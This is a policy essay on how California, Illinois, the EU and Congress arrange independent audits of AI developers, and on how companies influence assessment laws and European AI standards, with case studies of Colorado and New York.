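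The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had opposed such bills partly because auditors need professional standards, proof of expertise and consequences for misconduct, and because, they argued, the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". They described the problem fairly, but their argument can also become an excuse for permanent delay, since few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire one.

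Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 address the supply of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the one that creates a public register. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit covered by the law. They must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

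The legislature weakened the auditor independence rules as it revised the bill. An earlier version prohibited an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version prohibits auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit. An auditor could apply for one days after finishing, as long as no other interest or relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

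The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must disclose their qualifications and propose the tests and metrics they would use. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

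The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for safety well above the minimum. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to do this for every industry. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore vet the people who apply the standards before it has settled the standards.

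Nobody has to hire a recognised organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the arrangement as voluntary and flexible. The two laws could still be useful elsewhere, since a company looking for its Illinois auditor could check California's register, and a future law could require audits without first having to create a profession. Virginia's HB 797 takes a slower route, providing for a study of licensing such organisations.

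### Legal protection for verified companies

If verification is voluntary, companies need a reason to pay for it. An early version of SB 813 offered one. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if a recognised private body had certified the model at the time of the injury. The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, and the plaintiff would have had to present evidence to the contrary.

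Supporters of legal protection for certified developers can argue that lawsuits are unpredictable, and that a developer has little reason to exceed the legal minimum if a jury may ignore the effort. A certificate that carried this protection would attract companies to stricter standards than a legislature could write. Certifiers could also update their tests in weeks, while amending a statute may take years.

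The objection is that the presumption would be worth the same to developers whether their certifier was strict or lenient. Since they would choose and pay the certifier, they would have a reason to find a lenient one. The state could withdraw a certifier's recognition, but it would probably act only after something had gone wrong. Injured people would also be at a disadvantage because most of the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files. They normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's effect would depend on how much evidence courts demanded. But a developer could present its certificate early and ask the court to dismiss the case before the injured person had seen those files.

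The final law removes the presumption. If somebody sues, an auditor's use of a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a sensible compromise while nobody knows how good the certifiers are. A company can show the jury a thorough audit, and the injured person can reply that the auditor examined an older version or never tested for the fault that caused the harm. California could offer stronger protection later if re-checks showed that certifiers were accurate. Even then, that protection should cover only the risks the certifier tested, and a company that hid evidence should lose it.

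### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing and following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests.

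The code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or meets the code's other conditions for a safe comparison. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

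The exception for similar models saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and two models with similar test scores may behave differently once customers connect them to other software. The exception for failed searches is understandable while evaluators are scarce, though a developer could cause a search to fail by offering poor access or a short deadline. The European AI Office should ask which evaluators the developer approached and why they declined.

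Illinois makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, but an auditor there could complete the audit without testing a model. The EU's evaluators test the model but don't necessarily check whether the company follows its own procedures. A developer that operates in both places may need both an audit and an evaluation, and neither would replace the other.

### Private auditors and government reviewers

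A government may be able to stop the release of a model that a private auditor has found dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier models need a regulator like the FAA, the US aviation authority. In the essay quoted by California's committee, he called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In 2024 his company was more tentative, saying it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective".

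The comparison with aviation is also a warning, because the FAA understood little about the 737 MAX's software. A government reviewer needs staff who can challenge the developer's engineers, but those people can usually earn more at the developer.

A discussion draft in Congress combined the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026. A federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The draft differs from the Illinois Act in three important ways:

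| | Illinois Act | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| **What the auditor judges** | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| **What the auditor can see** | Materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| **Who oversees the auditor** | Nobody in particular | The centre, which reviews results and can suspend or revoke licences |

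By December Congress had more proposals to consider. The news site Transformer described three major ones, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

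Requiring approval before release protects the public most if the reviewers are competent, but it is also the most damaging option if they are slow or political. Evaluators inside a company would see problems before a model was finished, but after a few years they might become too sympathetic to the company. Private auditing is easier to expand and allows auditors to specialise, but they depend on their clients. The sensible division gives government the tests that involve weapons and secret information, along with the power to stop a release, and has licensed auditors check the company's records and procedures.

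Illinois lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A federal law with weaker audit requirements therefore could not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress expressly overrode the state's law.

### Can auditors keep pace?

A yearly audit is slow compared with the release of new models. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. An auditor reviews each calendar year, takes three months to write the report and gives the company 30 days to publish it. The public might not learn about a fault in a January release until 16 months later, after the company had released five more models.

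The findings of a compliance audit stay current for longer, because it mostly checks habits that change slowly, such as whether managers wait for test results before they approve a release. A judgement that a model is safe can go out of date quickly, because a new model may have abilities that the old tests didn't cover.

Outsiders can already make such judgements when a company cooperates. In October 2025 the research organisation METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the company's reasoning. The review was closer to Anthropic's later proposal than to the Illinois audit, since METR assessed the argument itself. But Anthropic had volunteered, and a single review of one kind of risk doesn't show that there are enough experts to examine every large developer each year,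 let alone to do so above the lowest AI Assurance Level.

The laws allow more delay than the shortage of experts justifies. California's criteria for verification organisations are due in 2028 and its register in 2029. Illinois could get more from its first audits by adding the event-triggered reviews that Brundage and colleagues suggest. If a company raised a danger threshold, or released a model that had crossed one, the auditor could examine that decision within a few weeks and leave the rest for the yearly report.

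## How companies influence the rules for assessment

Trade associations argued against mandatory audits in California, and the state left audits out of its law on frontier developers, but that doesn't prove that the associations' arguments were the reason.

Companies can influence an assessment rule while legislators draft it and when the systems it covers are defined. They can also help write the technical standards that fill in its details. The way they comply then gives vague duties a practical meaning. Outsiders usually see more of the drafting than of the later stages.

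Companies had far more access to legislators than anyone else while the AI Act was being drafted. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 66% of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in part of 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) calls the Act's reliance on self-assessment an important win for industry. The Act's recitals give a different reason for that reliance, which is that certifiers lack experience outside product safety. Lobbying and certifiers' inexperience may both have contributed, and the number of meetings doesn't show which mattered more.

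In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding test for claims that an industry has captured its regulator. A critic must show what the public interest required, that the rule shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the shift. For an assessment rule, good evidence would be a company's written request followed by a matching change in the text, with no better explanation. Meetings, donations and seats on committees show only that a company had the opportunity to influence the rule. New York City's narrowed definition of a hiring tool only partly passes the test, because the city didn't record who asked for which change.

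### How procedures come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work but didn't define it. In *Working Law* (2016), she describes a process with six stages:

1. Legislators pass a law with vague duties.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers tell employers what the law requires, often exaggerating the risk of a lawsuit.
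3. Employers create visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures.
4. Managers reinterpret the law in business terms, so that a complaint about racism may become a "personality clash".
5. Employees and their lawyers start to treat the structures as compliance, and some people with good cases never sue.
6. Judges accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work.

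Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates partly determine what the law means. She and her colleagues tested the last stage in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the person suing had little clout, or when the case depended on something judges couldn't observe, such as a motive.

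The study doesn't measure whether the employers who won had discriminated. Some structures do help. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 workplaces and found that those that made particular staff responsible for diversity later had more women and Black employees in management, while diversity training did little. A court that gives employers the same credit for either measure therefore rewards them for training that does little.

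The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies respond to vague privacy duties by appointing privacy officers, carrying out impact assessments and training staff. Many also buy compliance software, so the vendor's engineers decide which legal duties the software covers and which it leaves out. A company can complete every form and still collect as much data as before. Waldman relied largely on interviews, which are good evidence of how people in companies understand the law, but he has less evidence than Edelman that courts accept these measures as compliance.

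Facebook's privacy reviews show how assessment can go wrong even when an outside firm does it. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the programme effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users without their permission.

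Something similar could happen to the ranking tool. Suppose a law firm advises developers to meet the AI Act's vague accuracy requirement by documenting one overall accuracy figure and having a committee approve it. If most developers follow this advice, an inspector may come to treat a committee as normal and its absence as suspicious. The inspector might then accept a file that has a signed approval but no test on employment gaps, even though the legislature never decided that a committee was enough.

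Harmonised standards make this process faster and more open. American judges took decades to accept employers' procedures as compliance, while a standard under the AI Act has legal effect as soon as the Official Journal cites it. The European Commission reviews each standard first, which nobody did for the employers' complaint procedures. But companies help to write the standards, which tend to cover processes more than results. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this focus on processes makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

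### How Europe writes its AI standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. A harmonised standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission requests it. For high-risk AI, it first did so in May 2023.
2. Experts from the national bodies write a draft in one of the committee's working groups.
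3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary shortcut that skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time, but the standard could be published with a real fault that a disability organisation had pointed out during the enquiry.

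The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, describes the other harmonised standards as still in development. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in progress. The other published standards, such as one on the skills of AI ethicists, give no presumption of conformity.

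The standards that matter most to the ranking tool are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published in January 2027 and the logging standard on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*). EN 18286 reached the Official Journal three months after adoption. If the logging standard takes as long, developers will have about three months to apply it before the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027.

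### Who may take part, and what it costs

A company joins standards work through a national standards body, usually for a membership fee. A small German firm can join DIN, while a multinational with offices in seven countries can join seven national bodies, each with a vote. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who had the same line manager, raised their hands together and made very similar points.

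EU law gives four organisations a role in setting standards. They represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and they receive EU grants but have no vote. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

Where membership is public, industry dominates the national committees that prepare the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These figures may understate the gap between industry and civil society, because not every member helps write the standards. An officer at one national committee said that about twenty people there keep track of the standards and at most five write them.

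### Checking the count

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory looked for people who mentioned the committee online, mostly on LinkedIn. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory's main finding is that corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the experts it identified. The arithmetic is correct, but the sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share could be from 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for either, to 68%, if all of them did. The group sees no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems optimistic, since a consultant has more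 reason than a civil servant to advertise the role to possible clients.

The European Commission described the committee's makeup differently in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't see how many people answered.

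The two counts may be compatible. If self-employed consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, its corporate count would leave out some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory included. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share in the Observatory's sample falls to 38%. The dispute is therefore largely about whom the consultants represent, and they don't have to name their clients.

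CEN and CENELEC didn't give a count of their own. In their answer, which was attached to the Commission's, they said their transparency efforts went beyond what was customary, citing the public enquiry, the committee's website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who else took part.

The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. These findings don't settle how much influence companies have.

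Neither count measures influence well. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, and the company hosted a meeting of the full committee at its Dublin office in February 2024. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but chooses which questions to ask and how hard to push. But the small-business organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

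### A dispute over the meaning of risk

The history of EN 18286, the European quality management standard for AI, is better evidence of companies' influence than the head counts, because it shows what companies wanted and what happened to the text. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an expert who worked on the committees for both standards, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard.

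Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a developer of hiring software could have followed it while weighing harm to applicants against its own lost opportunities and profit. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for the Act.

The committee then went through the international standard line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest, so the companies didn't get the text they wanted. But the dispute delayed the work by over a year, and late standards later helped to justify postponing the high-risk duties. Some interviewees suspected that companies had caused delays on purpose, but this is an inference. Companies that sell in many countries have an honest reason to want one standard, and a sincere belief in international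 standards would have produced the same delay.

Editors of international standards still have an advantage. More than a third of the standards in progress in 2024 were highly similar to international ones. Of the seven international standards with a named editor, six had editors who worked for companies.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first broad US state law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. It would have required companies that used such systems for hiring, lending or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. The law was due to take effect in February 2026.

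Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and said in his signing letter that he worried about its complex compliance rules. A month later, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor promised in an open letter to revise it. An attempt to revise it failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, negotiations between technology companies, consumer groups and legislators collapsed, and the legislature only postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026.

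Pressure from outside Colorado came later. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the old law and dropped the impact assessments. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and explaining unfavourable ones.

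xAI and the federal government may have hastened the end of the assessments, but the dates don't show that they caused it. The governor had doubts before either of them acted, and in March 2026, a month before the lawsuit, his working group proposed a narrower law based on notices. The lawsuit and the federal threat may have persuaded reluctant legislators to accept that proposal quickly, but nobody has shown that they would otherwise have refused. There is stronger evidence that business objections delayed the original law, because the legislature delayed it just after talks with those businesses failed.

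The hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test to meet would be showing that the public lost something. Nobody carried out an assessment under the old law, so there is no record of whether the assessments would have prevented discrimination. Canada's experience suggests that some would have been vague. But applicants in Colorado did lose a document that the attorney general could have demanded.

### How New York's audit disappeared

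As introduced in March 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final text omits this requirement. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and the legislature enacted those changes in 2026.

Opponents of the bill applied unusual pressure. Trade groups asked the governor to veto it. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. President Trump's executive order followed in December, days before Governor Hochul signed the bill.

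However, legislators appear to have dropped the audit requirement before the two houses voted in June. If so, the veto campaign, the attack on Bores and the executive order came too late to have caused the change. A likelier cause is bargaining in the spring, when legislators had to win votes and heard the argument that there were too few auditors. This is an inference, because lobbying registers can show who lobbied on a bill but rarely show what wording they requested.

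The governor's later changes are easier to connect with the pressure on her. They replaced much of the bill with language close to California's law, removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These changes gave industry the weaker duties it had asked for. But Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, because the same rules in two large states are easier to comply with and to defend against federal attack.

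### When companies have a point

Some corporate influence improves rules. The engineers who know how to test a ranking tool mostly work for companies, and a standard written without them might require a test that nobody can run. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it couldn't apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, because an expert can declare an employer or a client and still take part.

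Small companies also have a fair complaint about fixed costs. A €60,000 assessment costs a developer with sales of €600,000 10% of its revenue, but costs one with sales of €600 million only 0.01%. Colorado's first law exempted some employers with fewer than 50 staff from the impact assessment, but a company with 60 would have had to do the same paperwork as one with 60,000. Large companies sometimes cite this problem when asking for exemptions that would mostly benefit themselves. A legislator can test their motive by offering the exemption only to small companies and seeing whether the large ones still support it.

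Some duties were unclear. Colorado's first AI law applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, a term that covered any output that assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A CV summary that a recruiter glanced at might have qualified. Asking for a clearer definition isn't evidence of regulatory capture, though a company may propose one that excludes its own product.

Companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, although one of its founders was funding the campaign against the sponsor of New York's. A large developer may support audits because it already does most of the work, because it hopes to avoid stricter rules, or because it thinks audits are right, and outsiders can't tell which from its endorsement. Audit firms gain customers when a law requires audits, and certifiers gain them when a standard requires certification. Their advice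 on audit laws deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's, especially if they recommend qualifications that only they have.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funded seats for civil society | Someone in the room can object while the text is still changing | A few people must cover many standards, and they have no vote |
| Published drafts and comments | Outsiders can connect a company's request with a change in the text | Experts may speak less frankly, and the standards bodies claim copyright |
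| Specifications written by government | Officials answerable to the public make the choices about rights | Officials may lack expertise, and companies will lobby them instead |
| Free access to finished standards | Small developers, applicants and journalists can see what the rules require | It comes after the important decisions |

The EU already funds civil-society seats, but the grants are small. They average about €4.2 million a year in total for the four organisations and have to cover all their standards work, from toys to AI. More money would help the organisations attend meetings, but they still wouldn't have a vote, and they would have little presence in the international committees where many of the texts begin.

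In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance. It can reject a standard but says it cannot rewrite the technical content. If a standard were still weak near the deadline, the Commission would have to either accept it or leave developers with none. Drafting common specifications early would strengthen its position, at least for the few questions that are mainly about rights, such as how large a difference between groups a developer must investigate.

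Free access to harmonised standards is the safeguard with the firmest legal basis. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards, because they form part of EU law. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the court didn't decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't extend to them, because a draft has no legal effect and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

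Publishing the comments would do most to settle arguments about capture, and it would take little extra work because the committee already collects them during the enquiry. Each comment could appear with the commenter's employer or client, the committee's answer and any resulting change. If a developer asked the committee to delete a test for employment gaps and the committee did so, a trade union could see both the request and the deletion, and challenge the committee's reason. If the committee refused, the developer's critics would have to acknowledge the refusal.
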